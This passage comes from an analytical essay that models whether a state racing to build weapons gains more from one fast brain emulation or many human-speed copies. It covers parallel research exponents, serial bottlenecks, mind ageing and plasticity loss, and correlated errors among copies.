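Few research problems are this tidy. If a failed attempt gave no hint about where to look next, the fast emulation would have to try the values one by one. It would find the right one after six months on average, while the copies would all finish at the end of the year, so its advantage would fall from about a hundredfold to twofold. The gain from speed in a search therefore depends on how much researchers learn from their failures.

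### The parallel exponent

Work that can be done in parallel rarely divides as neatly as Amdahl's law assumes. Researchers unknowingly repeat each other's work and spend time explaining their results. Economists summarise these losses with the parallel exponent λ, where N researchers produce N^λ times as much as one. Nothing is lost if λ = 1, while four researchers produce only twice as much as one if λ = 0.5.

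The exponent comes from the theory of economic growth. Many models of the early 1990s predicted that economies with more research would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this didn't fit the record of industrialised countries and proposed a modified model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

rate of technological progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

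where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent β reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find as discoveries accumulate. This affects fast emulations and copies alike, since it depends on what they have already discovered and not on how many of them discovered it.

Compared with one person at human speed, the output of N emulations at speed factor s is

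output = s × N^λ

On a fixed thinking budget, this equals C^λ × s^(1 − λ), so output rises with speed whenever λ is below one. The table gives the output for C = 1,000.

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 178 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 14 | 71 | 266 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The values at the far ends of the table warrant some scepticism. If λ were 0.5 at every team size, one emulation at 32 times human speed would match a thousand researchers, which is hard to believe for a project that needs chemists, programmers and metallurgists.

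A single exponent probably can't describe teams of every size. Under Amdahl's law with a tenth of the work serial, going from one copy to two raises output by 82 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.86. Going from 100 copies to 200 raises it by only 4 per cent, an exponent of 0.06. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar objection to forecasts of automated research. It considers it implausible that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already, as these forecasts assume. It argues that forecasters also need to know how quickly technology improves people's ability to use more research effort at once.

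Time spent talking could by itself make the exponent fall as a team grows. If each copy spent one per cent of its working time on each of its colleagues, a team of 50 would spend about half its time talking and produce as much as 25 copies working alone. Adding more members would then reduce its output. Organisations avoid this by having people report to a manager instead of talking to everyone. In Hanson's firm of 341, 256 people do the work and 85 manage. The share of managers stays near a quarter as such a firm grows, but messages pass through more levels.

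### Estimates of the exponent

Nobody can observe λ directly, so economists infer it from how much research pays. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, used the relation

return on research = λ × productivity growth ÷ share of output spent on research

In the United States, productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year, and industry spent 2.2 per cent of private business output on research. If no research were duplicated, the return would be 57 per cent. Jones and Williams took 30 per cent as a plausible lower bound on the returns that studies had found, which puts λ at at least about 0.5. Adding government research raises the spending share to 3.1 per cent and the lower bound on λ to about 0.74. Jones and Williams weren't confident enough to settle on one value, so they ran their model for values from zero to one.

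They also mention the economist Samuel Kortum's estimate of about 0.2, but they doubt it because he based it on patents. The number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, so it may be a poor measure of how much researchers discover.

Sequeira and Neves (2020) later reviewed many estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and nevertheless found the same low average, around 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort raises output by only 15 per cent. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by labour, the measure closest to the number of copies.

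The estimates vary so much partly because growth figures can't separate λ from β. If twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, they may be duplicating work, or the easy discoveries may have run out. In the long run, technology grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort, so growth data are mainly useful for estimating the ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from an estimate that β is 3.1 if researchers duplicate nothing, then adopts λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The ratios are 0.32 and 0.31, so both pairs fit past growth about equally well. But a thousand copies at human speed produce as much as one emulation at a thousand times human speed if λ = 1, and less than a fifth as much if λ = 0.75.

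Recent work on automated AI research mostly relies on judgement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that additional researchers might duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to divide up the most valuable work. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a penalty that grows with company size. Their assumptions correspond to an exponent of about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000.

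Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares speed and copies directly. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines replacing each human researcher in an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. It assumes λ = 0.6. It also assumes that the computing power available for experiments stays the same, so researchers who think more don't get more experiments. To represent this, it raises the contribution of thinking to a further power, α = 0.5:

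progress = (s × N^λ)^α

The thirtyfold increase in the number of copies then multiplies the pace of progress by 2.8, and the thirtyfold increase in speed multiplies it by 5.5. If thinking were the only input, the factors would be 7.7 and 30. A shortage of experiments therefore reduces the advantage of speed over copies from about fourfold to twofold. Physical tests would have a similar effect in a weapons programme.

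The difference is even smaller on a small budget. By Forethought's formula, ten human-speed emulations make progress 2.0 times as fast as one. Two emulations at five times human speed use the same thinking budget but make progress 2.75 times as fast as one at human speed, a gain of 38 per cent over the ten.

Economists' values of λ don't apply directly to emulations. Some of the duplication they measure comes from rival firms racing for the same patent, which one government could prevent within its own project. Human fields also tend to hire less able people as they expand, whereas the thousandth copy of a physicist is as good as the first. Both suggest a higher λ for copies. But copies of the same person are more likely than strangers to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which suggests a lower one. The data also come from research efforts that grew by a few per cent a year,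 so they are weak evidence about the effect of going from one researcher to a thousand within a week.

No published value of λ is above one, so on these estimates more copies are never better than more speed if both take the same extra hardware. Near an emulation's speed ceiling, more speed takes more hardware than more copies, and the better choice depends on the exact value of λ. On the 200,000 chips in the earlier example, the owner could run ten emulations at five times human speed or one at 9.9 times. The ten produce more unless λ is below 0.3. Under Amdahl's law, the single emulation finishes sooner only if more than about 45 per cent of the work is serial.

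### Problems that resist being divided

Computer scientists have a stricter way of asking whether extra workers can replace extra time, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks have only one possible number from the start, so several people can fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues call easy puzzles wide and hard ones deep.

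Their formal definition uses networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. The gates in a layer work at the same time, and each layer starts only after the one before has finished. A problem counts as parallel if such networks can solve it with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the number of layers no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. Like most computer scientists, Liu and colleagues assume that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial.

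One example of a calculation that has to be done in sequence is a row of cells that changes according to eight simple rules. Each new row depends on the one above, and in general the only way to find out what a distant row contains is to work through all the rows in between. Another example is a group of bodies that collide or attract each other. This is closer to weapons research, which uses many simulations of moving matter. These simulations have to calculate one moment after another, although separate processors can handle different regions of space within each moment.

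Copies can sometimes work on successive steps of a project at the same time by guessing the earlier results, but the number of copies needed soon becomes too large. Suppose a project has ten steps, each taking a year and giving a result of yes or no. One copy could start on the first step while two others started on the second, one assuming the first result will be yes and the other assuming no. Covering every possibility for all ten steps takes 1,023 copies, which finish the project in a year instead of ten. If each step had ten possible results, a thousand copies could cover only three steps. The number of copies needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the speed a single copy would need to finish in a year grows only in proportion. Guessing also fails if nobody can list the possible results beforehand, which is common in research.

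Many short attempts can still beat one long one if each short attempt has some chance of succeeding. If a researcher has a one per cent chance of a breakthrough in a year, a hundred independent one-year attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. But if the breakthrough requires ten years of connected thought, all hundred attempts will fail.

Part of Liu and colleagues' argument applies only to AI models. A typical language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing the next word, so it can complete only a limited chain of deductions in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit by letting the model use its earlier conclusions as input. People do the same when they keep thinking or make notes. Human-speed copies could therefore solve the same problems as a fast emulation, including those that need long chains of deductions,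 but they would take longer.

Their definition applies to any thinker, but it is little help in estimating how much of a real project is serial. They acknowledge that a problem that is serial in general may have many cases that divide easily, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A weapons designer who needs to know a pressure only to within ten per cent can often avoid the long calculation that would give it exactly.

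### A company with only a week

Real companies can't make their staff think faster, so nobody has directly measured how much research gains from faster thinking. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment about what would happen if staff thought more slowly. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computing over the time available.

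| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading company | Typical mixture of a leading company | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp's staff think 50 times more slowly than we do, so they get about a week of thinking done in a calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match a year of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that if having slower and fewer staff would slow progress this much, having faster and more numerous staff should speed it up by a similar amount. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

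The comparison changes speed, numbers and quality at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from speed. Greenblatt and Lifland's other assumptions give a rough indication. With an exponent of 0.3, the fiftyfold increase in staff multiplies progress by only 3.2. The fiftyfold increase in speed brings the total to about 160, before counting the better staff. Their best guess of 20 must therefore allow for something else that holds research back, most likely the fixed amount of computing. In Forethought's formula, gains of 10 and 20 correspond to values of α between about 0.45 and 0.6. This is close to Forethought's own 0.5, but both are judgements, and Forethought draws on the thought experiment.

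Greenblatt and Lifland also discuss why slowing down and speeding up might not have equal and opposite effects. People who have only a week lose much of it to getting started, so a year may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. They think 50 years might also be worth more than 50 separate years, because researchers would spend less time starting up and switching between tasks, but they expect this effect to be weaker. If they are right, doubling speed would slightly more than double output, at least until working for so long begins to harm the mind.

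Emulated people would need to run faster than AutomatedCorp's staff to get the same working time. AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three because its AI systems work around the clock, but emulated people would presumably still need sleep and leisure.

### Mixing fast and slow emulations

An owner doesn't have to run every emulation at the same speed. In the project of 1,000 person-years with a tenth of the work serial, a budget of C = 1,000 could run one emulation at a hundred times human speed and 900 copies at human speed. The fast emulation could complete the serial work in a year while the other copies did the remaining 900 person-years. A single emulation at a thousand times human speed would also take one year to finish the project.

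This works only if the other work can go on while the critical path advances. If all the other work had to wait for the critical path to finish, the owner should give the whole budget to one emulation for the first tenth of the year and then switch to copies. The project would still take a year, but the emulation would have to reach a thousand times human speed.

Most projects have several chains of work, and speeding up the longest helps only until another becomes the longest. Suppose a missile needs ten person-years of thought on its engine, six on its guidance system and four on its launcher. Each part has to be designed in sequence by a single emulation. The owner has a thinking budget of C = 10 and can run an emulation at up to five times human speed.

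With all three emulations at human speed, the engine takes ten years. Running its designer at 1.67 times human speed reduces this to six years, the same as the guidance system. Speeding up the engine designer alone any further would not finish the missile sooner, so the owner now has to speed up both designers until the engine and guidance system each take four years, the same as the launcher. After that, the owner has to speed up all three designers. The budget runs out when the engine, guidance and launcher designers reach five, three and two times human speed respectively, and the whole missile then takes two years.

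Ten human-speed copies would have taken ten years, because there was work for only three of them. Three emulations at equal speeds would have taken three years. A single emulation at ten times human speed would also have taken two years, but present chips probably can't run one that fast. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how long each line of research will take, so the owner would have to revise the speeds as the work went on, moving processors from the designers who were ahead to those who were behind.

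Hanson's fast managers are a mixture of this kind. A manager's decision is on the critical path whenever other people can't continue without it. If ten workers wait for a decision that takes an hour of thought, they lose ten working hours in total. A manager running at five times human speed takes 12 minutes, so they lose two hours. The decision takes the same amount of computation at either speed. Hanson finds it tempting to have one very fast emulation fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation.

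He makes a similar case for having one fast emulation write an entire complicated program. Programmers who share a large program have to agree on how its parts fit together, and a change to one part can break another. A single author knows why every part is the way it is. The same reasoning would apply to the overall design of a weapon, where a small change to one component can affect the weight, shape and power supply of the others.

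Hanson thinks slower specialists have the advantage on separate tasks. Someone who does two jobs is probably less suited to each than a person chosen for it, and loses time switching between them. He thinks combining the jobs is worthwhile only when coordination between them is important enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

The size of the hardware budget affects how much less skilled a fast generalist can be than a team of specialists and still finish as soon. Suppose a project needs ten person-years of specialist work, one of which is serial. A generalist running at ten times human speed needs twice as much working time as a specialist for everything except the serial part, and finishes in 1.9 years. Ten specialists at human speed also take 1.9 years if the serial and shared work can't overlap, and as little as one year if they can. If the project and the budget were both a hundred times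 larger, the specialists would take about 101 years without overlap. The generalist, now running at a thousand times human speed, could need a hundred times as much working time as a specialist for the shared work and still finish first.

The specialists also have to exist already. If a state had scanned only one physicist, and each speciality took five subjective years to learn, human-speed copies would spend their first five calendar years in training. One emulation running at a thousand times human speed could learn a hundred specialities in six months, if a single mind could retain them all.

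## Learning, ageing and shared errors

One emulation at a thousand times human speed could study a hundred specialities in six months, but it would experience 500 years in that time. Nobody knows whether a human mind could keep learning for so long. Copies at human speed avoid that problem, but each learns things that the others don't, and all of them start with the same weaknesses.

### What copies can share

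Separate copies can't pool their knowledge by merging their memories, so they have to write things down for each other or explain them. Learning alters a vast number of synapses, and the same synapse may have grown stronger in a copy that studied explosives and weaker in one that studied electronics. Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about cooperation among emulations, argues that there may be no easy way to combine minds that have adapted to different tasks.

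Suppose each copy works alone for a year and then writes a report that takes a day to read. Reading all the other reports would take each copy nine days in a team of ten and 2.7 years in a team of a thousand. Most copies would read only the reports that seemed relevant, and would miss connections that nobody thought to look for. Copies would also leave out of their reports what they couldn't easily put into words, such as a feeling for which approximations to trust. A single fast emulation keeps that knowledge, apart from ordinary forgetting.

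Copying saves training time when a project needs many people with the same skills. If a speciality takes five subjective years to learn, training ten emulations separately takes 50 person-years, while training one and copying that emulation takes five. A state with a short lead might not have time to train even one. On 100,000 H100-class chips, a single trainee using all the hardware would run at about 5.6 times human speed, by the earlier formula for signal delay, and would need nearly 11 months. The state would do better to scan someone who was already an expert. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and expects the scans to destroy their brains.

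An owner can also train several copies in different ways and keep only the best. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and starting the next round from the most successful. Each extra trainee raises the expected best result by less than the one before. If results followed a bell curve, the best of five would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand 3.2. A state with memory for only five emulations could therefore get more than a third of the benefit of training a thousand.

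### Copies made for one task

Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work through short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when the day is over. Many spur tasks take only a subjective hour. Hanson estimates that spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three. This is probably because a spur stops before it needs sleep or leisure, which take up half the day for someone who works 12 hours and two-thirds for someone who works eight.

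Shulman adds that the owner could choose when to copy an emulation, since people work much better when alert and interested than when tired or bored. The owner could save the emulation's state regularly, find the point at which it was most productive, and give every short task to a fresh copy from that point. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under about an hour. For a longer task, the emulation could first learn the background, and the owner could then save a new state and copy it for each part of the work.

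The project loses whatever a spur learns but doesn't write down. Suppose spurs do twice as much work per unit of hardware as a permanent worker, who gets 10 per cent more productive with each subjective year of experience. The permanent worker catches up after 7.3 subjective years, which is 7.3 calendar years at human speed but 2.7 days at a thousand times human speed. Spurs therefore suit a slow team with a short deadline better than a fast emulation. They also suit checking a calculation better than developing a new theory. *Shulman On Superorgs* warns that relying on brief copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation.

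### How long a mind stays flexible

Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, emulations will become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. The table shows how soon an emulation would reach an age of 200 subjective years after the scan.

| Speed factor (s) | Subjective time in a six-month lead | Wall-clock time to live 200 subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 200 years |
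| 5 | 2.5 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 500 years | 73 days |

If the 200 years count from birth, an emulation scanned at 50 would have 150 years left. At a thousand times human speed, it would use them up in 55 days. At human speed, or at the five times human speed that present chips might allow, this kind of ageing would hardly matter during a short lead.

Hanson expects minds to age because of a general tendency he describes in *Why Does Software Rot?*: systems that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without altering the rest, from its architecture, which isn't. The architecture gets harder to change as more content comes to depend on it. A physicist might similarly learn new facts for centuries but find it increasingly difficult to give up the assumptions that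 connect them.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some old software has become more flexible with age. Linux began as an operating system for one kind of personal computer, and engineers have since adapted it to run much of the internet and to underlie Android phones. *Why Does Software Rot?* answers that such systems last because they keep an architecture that suits a stable problem. If that is right, an emulation might work well on one type of weapon for much longer than 200 years but fail when the project needed a fundamentally different approach.

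Human lives provide little evidence about such great ages. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, processing speed and abstract thinking peak around age 20, but the best balance of abilities, counting experience, comes at about 55 to 60. Some of the later decline comes from ageing cells, which an emulation need not reproduce, so we can't infer from old people how a mind would change if its hardware stayed healthy.

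Artificial neural networks can lose the ability to learn even though nothing in them physically wears out. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of eight sizes on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a separate copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became less efficient at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. Larger models took longer to decline, but doubling a model's size less than doubled that time.

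Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lost much less of their ability to learn when tasks changed gradually. A researcher who moves slowly from one topic to the next might therefore keep more of this ability, though Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some loss even without abrupt changes. Brains learn by different rules and have far more connections than these networks, so the experiments support Hanson's general idea but don't show whether a mind would last one century or ten.

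An owner could deal with ageing by saving a newly trained emulation, running it for 90 subjective years, and then starting again from the saved copy. At a thousand times human speed, the owner would restart it every 33 days. If each new copy needed five subjective years to study its predecessor's notes, the project would lose about 6 per cent of its thinking time, along with everything the notes left out. The work could continue for centuries, but no single copy would remember all of it. However, a new copy might notice its predecessor's mistakes, because it would not have spent decades defending them.

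### The need for company

An emulation at a thousand times human speed would be alone unless other emulations ran at a similar speed. Its owner could slow it to human speed for an hour of conversation in each subjective day, but it would then lose almost 98 per cent of its progress, as it would with an hour-long review every day.

A fast companion needs less hardware. With C = 1,000, two emulations could each run at 500 times human speed, and both could work on the project. Hanson expects many teams of emulations to start together, retire together and find most of their friends within the team. A few companions might be enough for a subjective year, but nobody has tested whether a small group of people can stay sane and productive for a century with hardly any outside contact.

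A project that uses fast emulations would therefore probably run a small team rather than just one. Human-speed copies can talk to ordinary staff, and a spur that lasts an hour is too short-lived to become lonely.

### If the emulation learns imperfectly

All of this depends on the emulation being able to learn. If its synapses stay frozen, it can't form lasting memories, so running it faster finishes a short task sooner but doesn't let it do a longer one. The owner could restart it every few minutes and give it written notes, but if it stayed useful for ten minutes and took eight to read them, it would have only two left for new work. Extra copies could handle more short tasks, but they couldn't develop expertise either.

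Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, ranks models by how much their neurons can adapt. The lowest level has fixed connections, the next two have short-term and medium-term changes, and the highest, the only one Schons counts as faithful, has full growth and pruning of connections. He reports that no current model meets the standard for a faithful emulation, and that neuron models can become chaotic without intervention. The largest human-scale model he describes covered about five minutes of biological time, too short to test whether a mind would remain stable for years.

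An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first and then drift. For instance, its synapses might strengthen a little too easily, making each new conviction harder to revise. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through ten years in less than four days, perhaps before anyone noticed a problem. Human-speed copies would have the same fault, but each would drift for at most six months during a six-month lead.

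Speed would also help with testing, because the owner could observe ten subjective years in those same four days. At five times human speed, the test would take two years. But people normally change over ten years, so the testers would have to decide which changes came from experience and which from a fault. Replacing copies before they have time to drift avoids this problem but loses what they have learned. An imperfect emulation is therefore more useful for many short jobs than for a single very long job.

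### Why a thousand copies may be worth only two opinions

Copies of the same person start with the same knowledge and habits, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. This matters when a project has to rely on judgement, such as when estimating how long a component will last. Averaging different people's estimates usually helps because some are too high and others too low, but averaging the copies' estimates doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

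Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If each estimate has variance v, the average of N estimates has variance

v × [1 + (N − 1) × r] ÷ N

The average of N independent estimates would have variance v ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the copies are worth:

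effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

As N grows, this approaches 1 ÷ r but never exceeds it. If r = 0.5, for example, the copies are worth at most two independent judges, however many there are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same limit for repeated answers from a language model.

| Copies (N) | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
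| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Nobody can yet measure r for copies of a person, but researchers have measured it for AI models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli's figures for people on three similar sets of questions were higher, at about four to six independent judges. Copies of one person would probably be more alike than different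 people, at least until their experiences diverged.

The limit applies to the precision of an average, and a majority vote can do better. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all follow one shared opinion with a certain probability and otherwise decide independently. Suppose that probability is a half, and any opinion, shared or independent, has a 60 per cent chance of being right. When a thousand voters decide independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, so the group is right about 80 per cent of the time overall. Two independent judges could not match that by voting. But in a fifth of all cases the voters follow a shared opinion that is wrong, and adding more voters can't reduce that share.

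Shared errors do less harm when someone can recognise a correct answer. Bay and Yearick distinguish the chance that at least one attempt is right from the chance of choosing the right one. More attempts keep raising the first, as long as each has some chance of success, but stop improving the second if the most common answer is wrong. A thousand copies could therefore be very useful for finding a proof that a computer can check, but much less useful for deciding whether an untested design is safe. Even with a perfect check, the copies would miss any answer that their shared habits kept them all from trying.

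A single fast emulation doesn't solve this problem, because someone who reconsiders a question a thousand times may repeat the same mistake each time. The remedy is to scan several people. If errors were correlated at r = 0.5 between copies of one person and at r = 0.1 between different people, five copies would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and five different people to 3.6. The five people could take turns running at high speed on the same hardware, each giving an opinion before reading the others'. But the state would need to scan five people and train each of them, instead of training one and copying the result.

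### How well copies would cooperate

Shulman argues that copies could cooperate far better than ordinary colleagues. They start with the same values, and an owner could test those values by putting copies in staged situations and examining their software. Some emulations might also agree to let the owner delete them after a short time and replace them with fresh copies, which would keep their aims from diverging. Shulman calls a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared purpose a superorganism.

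Some people might accept this because they think they survive in a copy. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts dying for their country, if other copies can carry on their lives and commitments.

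*Shulman On Superorgs* accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate more easily, but doubts that shared values would help as much as Shulman expects. People with identical aims can still coordinate badly, and ordinary agreements could provide most of the same benefits. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy will have and when that copy will end. The post also suggests that making minds more loyal to a team might make them less mentally agile.

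Close cooperation among copies could make shared errors harder to correct. *Hanson's Predictions*, a blog post that quotes *The Age of Em*, includes a passage suggesting that copies who openly disagree will come to see themselves as different people. Groups of copies may therefore discourage disagreement to stay united. Research projects need members who look for faults in each other's work, so an owner would have reason to have an emulation of someone else check the copies' work.

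Because the copies share values, they could also turn against the owner together. If one copy of a physicist decides that a weapon is too dangerous to build, the others may well agree once they hear its reasons. The owner could restart them all from a copy saved before any of them objected, but the restarted copies might reach the same conclusion when they learned the same facts.

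## Which mode speeds up weapons research more

A state with a working emulation and a lead of a year or two has to finish its weapon before a rival catches up. Part of that time goes on building and testing, which take as long for emulations as for anyone else. If X is the time they add, the formula for a project's elapsed time becomes

elapsed time = W × [q ÷ s + (1 − q) ÷ C] + X

where W is the number of person-years of thinking the project needs and q is its serial share. To finish within a lead of length L, the state needs a speed of at least

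s = W × q ÷ [L − X − W × (1 − q) ÷ C]

If the amount in square brackets is zero or less, no speed is high enough.

The examples below start with C = 1,000, so the state can run 1,000 copies at human speed, 200 at five times human speed or one at a thousand times human speed. That would take about half the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. It would also require a machine that can run one copy at n times human speed using no more hardware than n copies at human speed. A later example uses a smaller machine with a low maximum speed.

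### A design problem with almost nothing to test

Suppose the state wants software that a computer can test almost instantly, so X is close to zero. The project needs 100 person-years of thinking, and ten of those must be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before.

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Time for serial thinking | Time for shared thinking | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
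| 1,000 | 1 | 10 years | 33 days | 10.1 years |
| 200 | 5 | 2 years | 33 days | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 days | 33 days | 37 days |

Speed wins easily here, and no number of extra copies at human speed would change that.

With a lead of two years, the state needs to run emulations at 5.2 times human speed or faster, and with a lead of one year it needs 11 times. On a machine limited to five times human speed, the project misses the two-year deadline by about a month, unless the copies can do the shared work while the chain advances. At six times human speed, the project takes 1.8 years and beats the rival. Going from a hundred times human speed to a thousand saves only another month. The state can therefore lose the race if its speed ceiling is too low, but it needs far less than a thousandfold speedup to win.

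### A weapon that takes two years to build and test

If the project needs two years of building and testing on top of the same thinking, it takes 12.1 years at human speed, 4.1 years at five times human speed and 2.1 years at a thousand times. The fastest option is now only about twice as fast as the middle one, compared with 21 times as fast without the building and testing. A state with a two-year lead loses the race in every case, so it would do better to choose a weapon that takes less time to build.

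The project takes almost the same time in either mode if the designers already know most of what they need. If the serial chain lasts only six months, the project takes 2.6 years at human speed, 2.2 at five times that speed and 2.1 at a thousand times. A ceiling of five times human speed would then delay the state by just over a month.

Most weapons are tested several times, and the design changes between tests. Suppose the two years of testing consist of eight three-month rounds, and the ten-year chain consists of eight designs that each take 1.25 subjective years. If the designers wait for each result before starting the next design, the project takes four years at five times human speed, leaving aside the shared thinking.

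They could instead spend the three months of each test working on the next design. One copy could assume that the test will succeed, and others could each assume a different fault. At five times human speed, three months is 1.25 subjective years, just long enough to finish the next design before the result arrives. The project then takes 2.25 years. At human speed, each copy finishes only a fifth of the next design during a test, so the project still takes more than ten years.

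At a thousand times human speed, the emulation doesn't need to guess the result, because it can produce a new design within 11 hours of seeing it. It finishes in almost exactly two years. A team at five times human speed finishes only three months later if it can predict the possible results. Each result it didn't predict adds another three months.

### A portfolio of independent projects

The state might also want many weapons that don't depend on one another. Suppose it has 1,000 projects, each needing one person-year of thinking followed by six months of testing, and enough sites to test different designs at the same time.

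| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | First project finished | Finished after 1 year | Finished after 18 months | Most designs in testing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 18 months | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 8 months | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 months | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

With a two-year lead, the two modes do equally well. With a one-year lead, the human-speed copies finish no projects, because all 1,000 designs reach the test sites on the last day. They also need twice as many test sites as the fast emulation, whose designs arrive one at a time. Limiting emulations to five times human speed does little harm, since the state still finishes 400 projects within the year instead of 500.

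The order in which projects are done matters more when they differ in length. *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (2021), a work on queues of computing jobs, compares two rules for choosing the next job. If the computer takes jobs in order of arrival, many small ones can wait behind a very large one, and the average wait grows as job sizes vary more. The average wait depends much less on that variation if the computer always takes the job with the least work remaining.

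A fast emulation should similarly start with the short projects. But nobody knows in advance how long research will take, and a project that looks short may turn out to be impossible. A single emulation could use up the whole computing budget on such a project unless its owner set a time limit for each one, whereas a thousand copies would lose only one worker to it.

Copies can finish more of the portfolio if they are better at their jobs, as Hanson expects of slower specialists working on separate tasks. Suppose each copy is a specialist, while the fast emulation is a generalist who takes twice as long over every project. In a two-year lead, the specialists finish all 1,000 projects and the generalist finishes 750. In a one-year lead, the generalist finishes 250 and the specialists still finish none. The generalist would also spend 1,500 subjective years on design work in the two-year lead,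 so its owner would probably have to restart it several times from a younger copy.

### The same choices on a machine with a low ceiling

The comparison so far assumes that running one emulation faster takes no more hardware than running extra copies. On present chips it would take much more. The next table assumes 200,000 H100-class chips, the corrected processing estimate, and nine microseconds of communication per time step. The chips have enough memory for the state to run at most ten emulations.

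The software project here is smaller, with ten person-years of thinking, four of which must be done in sequence. The weapon needs the same thinking plus two years of building and testing. The portfolio is 20 independent design problems that take one person-year each and need no physical tests.

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Software project | Weapon with X = 2 years | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
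| 10 | 1.9 | 2.48 years | 4.48 years | 1.08 years |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.64 years | 3.64 years | 1.26 years |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.26 years | 3.26 years | 1.80 years |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.35 years | 3.35 years | 2.70 years |

Two emulations finish the software project soonest. Putting all the chips into one emulation speeds up the serial part but loses more time on the shared part than it saves. With a two-year lead, every option except ten copies finishes in time. The order is the same for the weapon, but the differences matter less because every total includes two years of building and testing.

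Ten copies finish the portfolio in 13 months, while one emulation takes more than two and a half years because so much of its hardware sits idle waiting for signals. A state that wanted many modest improvements to existing weapons would therefore run as many copies as its computers' memory could hold. If it wanted one new weapon that depended on a long chain of ideas, it would run about two copies as fast as it could.

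### Races, defences and secrets

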